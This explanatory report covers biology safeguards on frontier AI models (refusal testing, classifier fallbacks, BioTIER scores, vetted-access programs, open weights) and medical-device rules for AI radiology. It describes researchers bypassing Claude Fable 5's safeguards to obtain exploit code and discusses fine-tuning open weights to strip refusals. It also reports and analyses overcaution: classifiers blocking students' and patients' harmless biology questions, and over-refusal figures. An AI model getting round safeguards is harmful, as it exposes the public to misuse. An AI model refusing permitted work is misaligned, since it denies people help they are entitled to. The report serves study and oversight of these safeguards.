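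The missing refusals mattered because attackers sometimes trick classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for vetted customers. Suppose a share *m* of hazardous requests gets past the classifiers and the model refuses a share *r* of those. If the two safeguards fail independently, a share *m*(1 − *r*) gets through. With *m* at 5%, a model that refuses 2.1% of requests lets 4.9% through, while one that refuses 90% lets through only 0.5%. With the classifiers switched off, *m* is 100%, and the version OpenAI first supplied would have let through 97.9%. (Independence is a generous assumption, since a disguise that fools a classifier may fool the model too.)

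A perfect score after a correction is less reassuring than one on the first attempt, because OpenAI knew which behavior SecureBio would check again. To make it harder to tailor a model to its tests, SecureBio gives developers only overall statistics, keeps some tasks entirely private and forbids developers to train on any of its tasks. But these rules can't guarantee that the new refusals extend to related tasks outside the tests.

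### What three weeks allows

SecureBio had a week to test GPT-5.5, and OpenAI kept the filters for biological content off throughout. SecureBio could therefore measure the model's knowledge, but not how well the complete set of safeguards would work. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access and delivering its final report, which left time to prompt several versions by hand, report a fault and test the correction.

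Testers can shorten computer-based work by running it in parallel. Six ReproBAIT tasks, with three 12-hour attempts each, would take nine days one after another but half a day with enough computers. Laboratory work is harder to shorten because adding incubators doesn't make cells grow faster. The trial of novices in a Massachusetts laboratory took eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis.

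Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". A three-month window would allow assessors to gather better evidence about laboratory skill, but they would still have to rely on judgment about weapons.

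SecureBio's early report on October 30 was probably as valuable as the length of the testing window. If SecureBio had saved everything for its final report, OpenAI would have learned of the missing refusals one full working day before launch. OpenAI could have postponed the release, but SecureBio had no power to force a delay.

### Who controls the published report

SecureBio follows AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent assessments. The Forum is a group of outside testers, and its standard covers access to models, conflicts of interest, the tester's control over its analysis, openness about methods, and the handling of sensitive information.

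SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model as close as possible to the planned product, as well as versions without safety training. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so publicly. Some developers pay for their assessments. SecureBio discloses this and accepts no funding that depends on the results.

SecureBio writes its own public reports. The developer sees each one before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but has no authority to remove unfavorable results. SecureBio also withholds details that might help an attacker, and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

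SecureBio aims to publish alongside the developer's own report, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. But customers could not read its public summary for GPT-6.2 Astra until December 2, 15 days after the release, although OpenAI had received the findings in time to act on them.

AEF-1 has two weaknesses. SecureBio helped write the standard and reviews its own compliance with it, so a skeptical reader might want an independent check. The standard also doesn't give testers a right to access models. A developer that disliked a report could decline to invite the tester back, which gives testers a reason to soften their criticism even if no money is involved. SecureBio did publish an embarrassing finding, though OpenAI had already dealt with it.

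Developers' own reports also need standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), written partly by SecureBio staff, proposes one for reports on chemical and biological tests. Developers would disclose what their tests measure, how they ran them and how the results informed their decisions. Knowing how the results informed OpenAI's decisions would make GPT-6 Astra's High rating easier to check.

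### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none.

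The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government scientists could compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons. A nonprofit such as SecureBio can't do this. But outsiders can't examine the methods or results of classified tests.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes more of its biology research than CAISI does, including its study of novices writing procedures for recovering a virus. Both agencies also test safeguards. OpenAI lists joint red-teaming of its protections against biological misuse among the results of its agreements with them.

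Both agencies depend on voluntary cooperation, and the UK institute's access to models proved insecure in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that model was available only to a set of US organizations.

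Mythos 5.1 was a bad model for another government to leave untested, because the results might have supported or challenged the judgments of the few graders behind Anthropic's CB-2 decision. In October, the Trump administration reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

The US government has also set up a more formal review, which seems to be mainly about hacking. It stems from an executive order of June 2, 2026, which called for voluntary government vetting of the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House finished the framework in August, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White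 House had not published it as of September 10, so outsiders could not check whether it covered biology.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government took its most drastic action against a released model on June 12, ten days after that order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

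There is no public evidence that biology played any part. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain its concern, so biology cannot be ruled out. But later accounts from both sides are about cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic disputes this because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Both accounts describe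 the bypass as a cybersecurity problem, and Anthropic responded with a new classifier to block the behavior in the report.

Fable 5 also launched with broad biological safeguards. Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer most requests about biology and chemistry because the company was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough.

The same thing could happen in biology. Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. This testing did not prevent the suspension, since nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it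 into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

Anthropic could measure the added ability in the Amazon case by giving the same software to other models and comparing the results. A biological bypass would be harder to measure, because a plausible answer may fail in the laboratory and testing it there would take longer. The government might have to decide before it had the evidence.

Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to models and safeguards when a new model materially advances abilities relevant to national security. It also wants formal rules that apply to every leading developer. According to Axios, OpenAI has pressed for a codified process too, after the government allowed it to release only a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Both companies object to officials deciding case by case.

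### What the law requires

The EU and two US states have written binding rules, but none requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must assess four specified risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

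California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban and made the act similar to California's law.

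| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, for signatories | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Risk assessment at release | Full report to the EU's AI Office | Public summary | Public summary |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

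Under California's SB 53, OpenAI could have released GPT-6.2 Astra without showing it to SecureBio or anyone else, as long as it disclosed this. The law also allows OpenAI to publish its report on the day of release, as it did with the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The EU code is stricter and requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or they looked for evaluators and found none. But the code's fuller report goes to a regulator, so the public may learn less from it than from a summary published under SB 53.

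These laws do little about wrong medical answers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a few listed kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Misreading one scan for each of 1,000 patients would not meet that definition. The AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, including effects on public health, but medical error is not among the four risks that every signatory of the code must assess. Medical device law covers some products that give medical answers, depending on their makers' stated purpose for them.

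## Restricting who can use advanced biology abilities

The EU's rules and the American state laws don't determine who may use a model after its release, so developers mostly decide for themselves. For biology, leading developers have begun to offer the same model under different terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but organizations have to apply to use Mythos. OpenAI similarly separates the public GPT-6 Astra from GPT-Rosalind-6.

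### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice saying so.

Anthropic lifts the safeguards on Mythos 5 one field at a time. The model's first users were defenders of computer networks, who got a version without the cybersecurity safeguards. For biologists, Anthropic planned a version that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones.

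Anthropic extended its blocks beyond questions about weapons because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The skill is useful to gene therapists, but Anthropic fears it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

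The fallback to a weaker model makes Fable's test scores hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not fire, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. If the classifiers block a share *b* of the questions on a test, then:

Fable's score = (1 − *b*) × *M* + *b* × *O*

Here *M* is the Mythos score on the questions that get through, and *O* is the Opus 4.8 score on the blocked ones. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. At that rate, the score still mainly reflects Fable. But another firm, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. With *b* close to 1, a biology score for Fable 5 is almost entirely a score for Opus 4.8, so it measures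 almost nothing of the ability the safeguards are meant to contain.

### How Anthropic loosened the blocks

Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to narrow the safeguards. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed requests from safeguarded ones, describing harmless uses in much more detail. They then retrained the classifier on new data prepared from these rules. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked and went to Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

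Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security reports that in early testing the model had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, though it still blocked most biology research.

The total reduction is unknown because neither announcement compares Fable 5.1 with the August version of Fable 5. Multiplying these two figures would give the total only if Fable 5.1 blocked as often as the August version. In that case, of every 100 blocks at launch, 15 would have remained in August and 9 in November.

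Fewer blocks can mean that a classifier has become better at recognizing harmless requests or worse at recognizing harmful ones. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, and it describes the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as no less robust than those on 5.1. The August announcement gave no figure for how many harmful requests get through.

Some overblocking is unavoidable because attackers are rare. Suppose that 10 in every million biology requests come from someone planning harm, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. It would stop about 10 harmful requests and 50,000 harmless ones. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would still leave 7,500. (These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar imbalance.)

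Vetted access for biologists arrived later than the looser classifiers. In June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. *Made with Fable 5.1* later described an access program that Anthropic had developed with the US government, and by November the company had expanded its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved professionals get Mythos and some other Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

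### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the June 2026 version in its GPT-Rosalind series, extra training in biology, whereas GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relied on access controls as the main safeguard. Yet the model did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.5 on the virology troubleshooting test, because OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology. At least in virology, the restricted model was therefore less likely to refuse questions but no more capable than the ordinary one.

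To get access to GPT-Rosalind, an organization must show that it has a mission in life science or a related field, a credible use for the model, suitable oversight of its research, and the means to control who uses the model. OpenAI also runs business verification and compliance checks on non-government applicants to catch fraudulent ones. Selected government bodies have a separate route for work on biosecurity, biosafety, public health preparedness and biodefense. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a subscription does not by itself give access. The series was a research preview until September 11, when it became available to eligible organizations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

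Under the June terms, an approved customer had to give access to the model only to staff with a legitimate need, end that access when the need ended, and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI looked for signs of misuse using methods including automated classifiers and patterns across an account, but did not use the automated monitors that block answers in real time on its public models. It also had specialists review some of the riskier activity. Human review matters because a dangerous project and a vaccine project may involve the same steps, and a reviewer can compare the activity with the purpose OpenAI approved. OpenAI could ask the customer for an explanation, narrow its access or revoke it.

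Review after the fact could stop a project that needs the model's help for months, as OpenAI expects a novice's would. An expert who lacked only one piece of information would be harder to stop, because review can't take back an answer that someone has already received.

Approving an organization also doesn't establish that everyone in it can be trusted. If one authorized user in 10,000 would misuse the model, an organization with 200 users would have a 2% chance of including at least one such person, while a program with 20,000 users would have an 86% chance. The customer's own controls therefore matter as much as OpenAI's initial checks, and a program becomes riskier as it grows even if the admission standard stays the same.

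The model for vetted users is still restricted. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of attempts at the tacit-knowledge questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra, so a vetted user would get about 20 more answers per 100 attempts than from Astra.

The June version's benefits look modest on OpenAI's own tests. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on questions about real laboratory procedures, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. In medicinal chemistry it scored 27.5% against 25.1%, and in genomics 21.6% against 20.4%. These tests may understate how much vetted scientists gain, since they also save the time spent rewording questions that the public model refuses.

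Developers may have a commercial interest in who gets approved. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments and plans to run drug programs. The company chooses which drug developers can use Mythos while planning to develop drugs itself. It plans to do preclinical work in areas that traditional companies find unattractive, which would limit the conflict, and there is no sign that it has turned away a rival. Still, a rejected applicant might reasonably want someone else to review the decision.

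### BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a safeguard lets dangerous requests through and whether it turns harmless ones away. It sorts 542 prompts into three sets according to who should get an answer. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, and reviewers had to agree on each one in three rounds of review.

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
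|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including safe questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The "refuse" score is the share of the 398 prompts in the first two sets that a model declines. The "permit" score is the share of the third set that it answers. Neither score means much alone, because a model could get a perfect "refuse" score by declining every prompt or a perfect "permit" score by answering every prompt.

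The researchers gave each prompt to a model ten times, without tools. If the developer's filter blocked the request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the reply contained the specific information requested. A reply that gave the information with warnings counted as an answer, and one that gave only generalities counted as a refusal.

Across 52 models, refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models had permit scores above 98%, but Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 76.3%. Most of the harmless prompts it refused were close to the boundary, such as basic questions about a dangerous subject.

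The four most cautious models also shared a weakness. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts they answered, a pattern that an overall score would have hidden. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme, so an attacker who came across it could exploit almost any of them.

### Why behavior drifts after launch

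On July 2, 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models with the same prompts and grading as in May and found that three had changed substantially.

| Model | Refuse score in May | Refuse score on July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Permit scores moved by no more than about 2 points. Gemini's results suggest how such a change can happen. In May, all of its refusals came from the model itself, but in July almost all came from an external filter. Google had apparently added or tightened a classifier, which a developer can do at any time without changing the weights or announcing a new version.

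SecureBio's autumn retests found more drift. Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37% of harmless prompts to 57% in a week, or about 28 more of the 144 prompts, while its refuse score stayed near 99%. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, so this is the best independent evidence that the company could loosen its classifiers without letting much more dangerous material through.

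Even after that change, Opus 5.5 refused 43% of the harmless prompts, while Sonnet 4.6, the model that refused most often in the earlier study, had refused 24%. Anthropic's newer safeguards were still far more restrictive than its older ones on this test.

A system card describes the safeguards at launch, so it would not show that GPT-5.5's refuse score later fell by 15 points. If the safeguards on a High model can change every few weeks, someone has to keep checking, for as long as the model is in use, that they are still sufficient.

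BioTIER covers only part of what safeguards have to withstand. Each test is a single plain-text message, with no attempt to trick the model and no follow-up questions. Marshall and colleagues plan to add images. The scores also do not reflect whether an answer was correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave good ones.

### Blocked health questions and coursework

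Fable 5's early classifiers flagged questions from biology students and from people asking about their own symptoms and test results. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the overblocking as a running joke and mentions a user who complained that the model would not explain how babies are made. The classifiers also stopped some sessions partway through a task because of harmless requests.

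Anthropic replied that it had chosen this knowingly, because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. At launch it reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, and blocked users still got an answer from Opus. It also argued that harmful and beneficial requests can be very hard to tell apart. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

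The vaccine and captopril examples justify caution about laboratory research, but they give little reason to restrict explanations of cholesterol results or help with homework. Within about two months of the launch, Anthropic had rewritten its rules to allow most such questions, which suggests that more preparation could have prevented much of the trouble. And although the average was 5% of sessions, a nurse or biology student might raise a blocked topic in nearly every session.

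The fallback, a safeguard against misuse, may also have increased the risk of harm from medical errors for people who posed no threat. Someone whose question about a symptom went to Opus 4.8 got an answer from a less capable model. The increase in risk was probably small for any one person.

### The puzzle of Opus 5

When Fable declines a virology request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which has looser safeguards. The two models score similarly on virology tests, so an attacker who wanted advice on a failed virus culture might lose little by asking Opus 5 in the first place. Sending declined requests to Opus 5 would make sense if it were much less capable in virology.

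Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable and can't help a malicious user as much. That can be true even if their virology scores are close, because the virology tests mostly measure troubleshooting of known methods. Anthropic broadened Fable's safeguards because of what well-resourced attackers might do with its ability to carry out research. A scientist with a laboratory may care more about which model can design a molecule and recover from its own mistakes along the way than about which answers more questions correctly.

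However, Opus 5 can also do practical work. In the ReproBAIT tests, its rebuilt version of a protein-design program performed as well as the original. Anthropic's case would be more convincing if it published the two models' results side by side on the research tasks that led it to treat them differently.

Anthropic has since given its next Opus model, Opus 5.5, stricter safeguards, similar to those on Fable 5.1. But when Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, blocks a biology request, the request still goes to the older Opus 5. A user can therefore get more help with biology through a request that Fable 5.2 blocks than by asking Opus 5.5 directly.

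### Open weights

All of these arrangements depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for everyone when the government restricted it in June, and OpenAI can revoke a customer's access to GPT-Rosalind. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them, and no one can recall the copies. Users can run the model without the classifiers and can train it further to remove its refusals.

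A test of an open model therefore has to consider how others might modify it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as a capable attacker might, to maximize its performance in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had not rated High. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but not substantially so. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

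The study was a much more demanding test than asking the released model dangerous questions. But o3 was a lenient standard, since it had already outscored nearly all the virologists who took the VCT. Comparing new models with existing open ones can also allow a long series of small gains. If each new model adds 3 points to the best open score on some test, ten releases add 30 points, though no single release seems to matter much.

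More recent evidence shows that a strict policy at one company can do little by itself. The open models in the BioTIER study were all in the lower half of the range for refusing dangerous prompts, with the larger gpt-oss model refusing the most, at 47.1%. Someone willing to try several models would meet even fewer refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and a group of six models answered 388. The remaining 10 were the only prompts that every model consistently refused.

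Restricting the strongest models is still worthwhile if they give better answers, as they usually do. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, a figure Marshall and colleagues cite. If biology follows the general pattern, an ability that Anthropic restricted in June would have been available without restriction by about October. But the estimate covers overall ability, and open models might lag further behind in laboratory science, where some of the best training data is private.

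Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the most dangerous material from models' training data. Unlike a classifier, this protection stays with the weights when someone downloads them. It would be incomplete, because a user could train the model on the missing material or, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, connect it to the web.

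## Medical products and the review of devices

The risk frameworks and AI laws described so far do little about a misread scan. Medical regulators deal with such errors, but they regulate products rather than models, and they generally base their decisions on a product's intended use, which is the purpose its maker offers it for. A company that sells hospitals a vision-language model for finding collapsed lungs on X-rays is selling a medical device and will usually need a regulator's permission. If it offers the same model as a general chatbot, it usually needs none, even though a user can upload the same X-ray and ask the same question.

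This approach makes sense because a regulator can't judge an error rate without knowing what the product is for. Missing 5% of collapsed lungs might be tolerable in a tool that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list, because the radiologist will read every scan anyway. It would be intolerable in a tool that decides which scans nobody reads. The weakness of the approach is that the maker states the purpose, but users can use the product for other purposes.

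A disclaimer doesn't always keep a product out of review. US regulators can also consider advertising and design, so a company that advertised its "general assistant" as a skin cancer detector would still be selling a device.

### When software is a device in the United States

In 2016, Congress removed some medical software from the legal definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, regulates medical devices in the US, and this document is its current guidance on software that helps clinicians make decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that software must meet four criteria to escape device regulation. In simplified form, they are:

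1. The software is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image or certain other medical signals.
2. It is intended to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports a health professional's decision.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently.

The first criterion rules out any tool sold for reading scans, however accurate it is. For this reason, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute expects little effect on traditional radiology AI (Carey, *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*). Models that work with text may not need review, for example when they summarize a radiologist's written findings on an X-ray, but a model that reads the X-ray itself does. A hospital could use one vision-language model for both jobs and face different rules for each.

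The 2026 guidance relaxed some other rules. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. Covington nevertheless sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. The relaxation doesn't cover software for patients, and CITI Program, a compliance training provider, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". A company therefore faces more regulatory risk if it offers a diagnosis to patients than if it offers the same diagnosis to their doctors.

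### What clearance requires

Most AI products for radiology reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, with the same intended use and no technical differences that make it less safe or effective. If no suitable predecessor exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the strongest evidence.

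Makers of software that marks suspected abnormalities typically test it on scans with known diagnoses, measuring how many abnormalities it finds and how many false alarms it raises. They may also have radiologists read scans with and without it. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes one such product, which received clearance in September. It runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but its output is conventional. It detects and locates suspected abnormalities, and an assessor can compare each mark with the known diagnosis.

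A free-text report is much harder to assess. MedTech Dive reports that by September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI. Several makers of report-drafting software have obtained "breakthrough" designation, which brings closer contact with the FDA and faster review but doesn't permit sales. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes Cognita CXR, reportedly the first such product in radiology to receive the designation. Its developer cites a preliminary 18% gain in reading efficiency. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reports that a second product had received the designation by June, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another in late November.

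Some people in the industry think the requirements are already too heavy. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* covers a request to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review, on the grounds that the process is burdensome and leads makers to sell narrower products in the US than elsewhere. The FDA rejected arguments for such an exemption in April 2026. In particular, AuntMinnie reports that the agency did not accept a broad claim about users' ability to detect performance problems. The trials of people working with models partly support the FDA on this point, since users often failed to notice wrong answers.

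### Change control plans

A developer can change a chatbot every few weeks, but a device maker that significantly changes a cleared product normally has to submit it to the FDA again. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result each change must achieve. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

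Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs. Its plan might allow retraining on images from two more brands of scanner, provided the new version finds at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test scans and raises false alarms on no more than 8% of the scans without one. Adding tumor detection later would be a new intended use and would need a new submission.

A good plan also has to limit how many times the maker can take the test. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Reusing one set of test scans makes the versions' results less independent, but it also lets the maker gradually learn which changes suit those particular scans.

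The FDA issued guidance on these plans in December 2024, and according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, 10.2% of new AI clearances included one by 2025. The plans suit a company that controls its own model, but a company that builds a device on GPT or Claude may not know when or how the underlying model will change. A change like OpenAI's August update to GPT-5.6 Sol would be a serious problem for a device maker unless its contract guaranteed access to the old version.

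### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021, though some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. Whether it covers a product depends on the maker's intended purpose, including what the maker claims in promotional material. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes, or in a higher class if an error could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upward, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated to assess devices. Lunit obtained certification under the MDR for a chest X-ray product that detects 12 types of abnormality (Lunit, 2025).

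AI devices that need review by a notified body also count as high-risk under the AI Act, so their makers will have further duties concerning training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start date for these duties, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone it to August 2, 2028. Until then, the MDR remains the main law governing these devices. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a chatbot developer's compliance with them is not evidence that the chatbot is fit to read a hospital's scans.

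Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced. Some software that would need review by a notified body in the EU falls into the lowest British class, so makers can certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to move such software into higher classes. For now, Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so an X-ray product certified under the MDR can be sold there without a second full review. The MHRA said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, while one adapted for a medical purpose probably is.

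### Generative X-ray reports in South Korea

South Korea has gone further than the US with generative imaging. In June 2026, its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved M4CXR, which drafts chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of normal and abnormal findings. According to *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026), the manufacturer ran a retrospective trial on existing X-rays from several hospitals, comparing the rate of incorrect diagnoses in the drafts with the rate in radiologists' reports. M4CXR was "not inferior" overall and in each of the four settings studied: outpatient, inpatient, emergency and screening.

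"Not inferior" is a weaker claim than "as good". Before a non-inferiority trial, researchers choose the largest deficit they will tolerate, called the margin. If *p* is the product's error rate, *q* the radiologists' and *δ* the margin, the product passes when the whole confidence interval for *p* − *q* lies below *δ*. With a margin of 3 percentage points, a product that made 2 more errors per 100 reports than the radiologists could pass if the trial was large enough. DEEPNOID's announcement gives neither the margin nor the error rates, so doctors can't tell from it how M4CXR compares with them.

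A study of a similar Korean product, AIRead, has the kind of numbers that are missing, though it is not presented as an approval trial. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used X-rays from 478 emergency patients at Seoul National University Hospital who had a fever or respiratory symptoms and a CT scan on the same day. AIRead and four other models wrote reports from the X-rays alone. Three chest radiologists graded these reports and the originals without being told who had written them, for a total of 1,434 gradings per source.

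| Source of report | Median length | Unacceptable, clinically significant misses | Usable with at most minor edits | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 10 words | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| Radiologists | 5 words | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| MedGemma | 275 words | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 words | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 words | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 32 words | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

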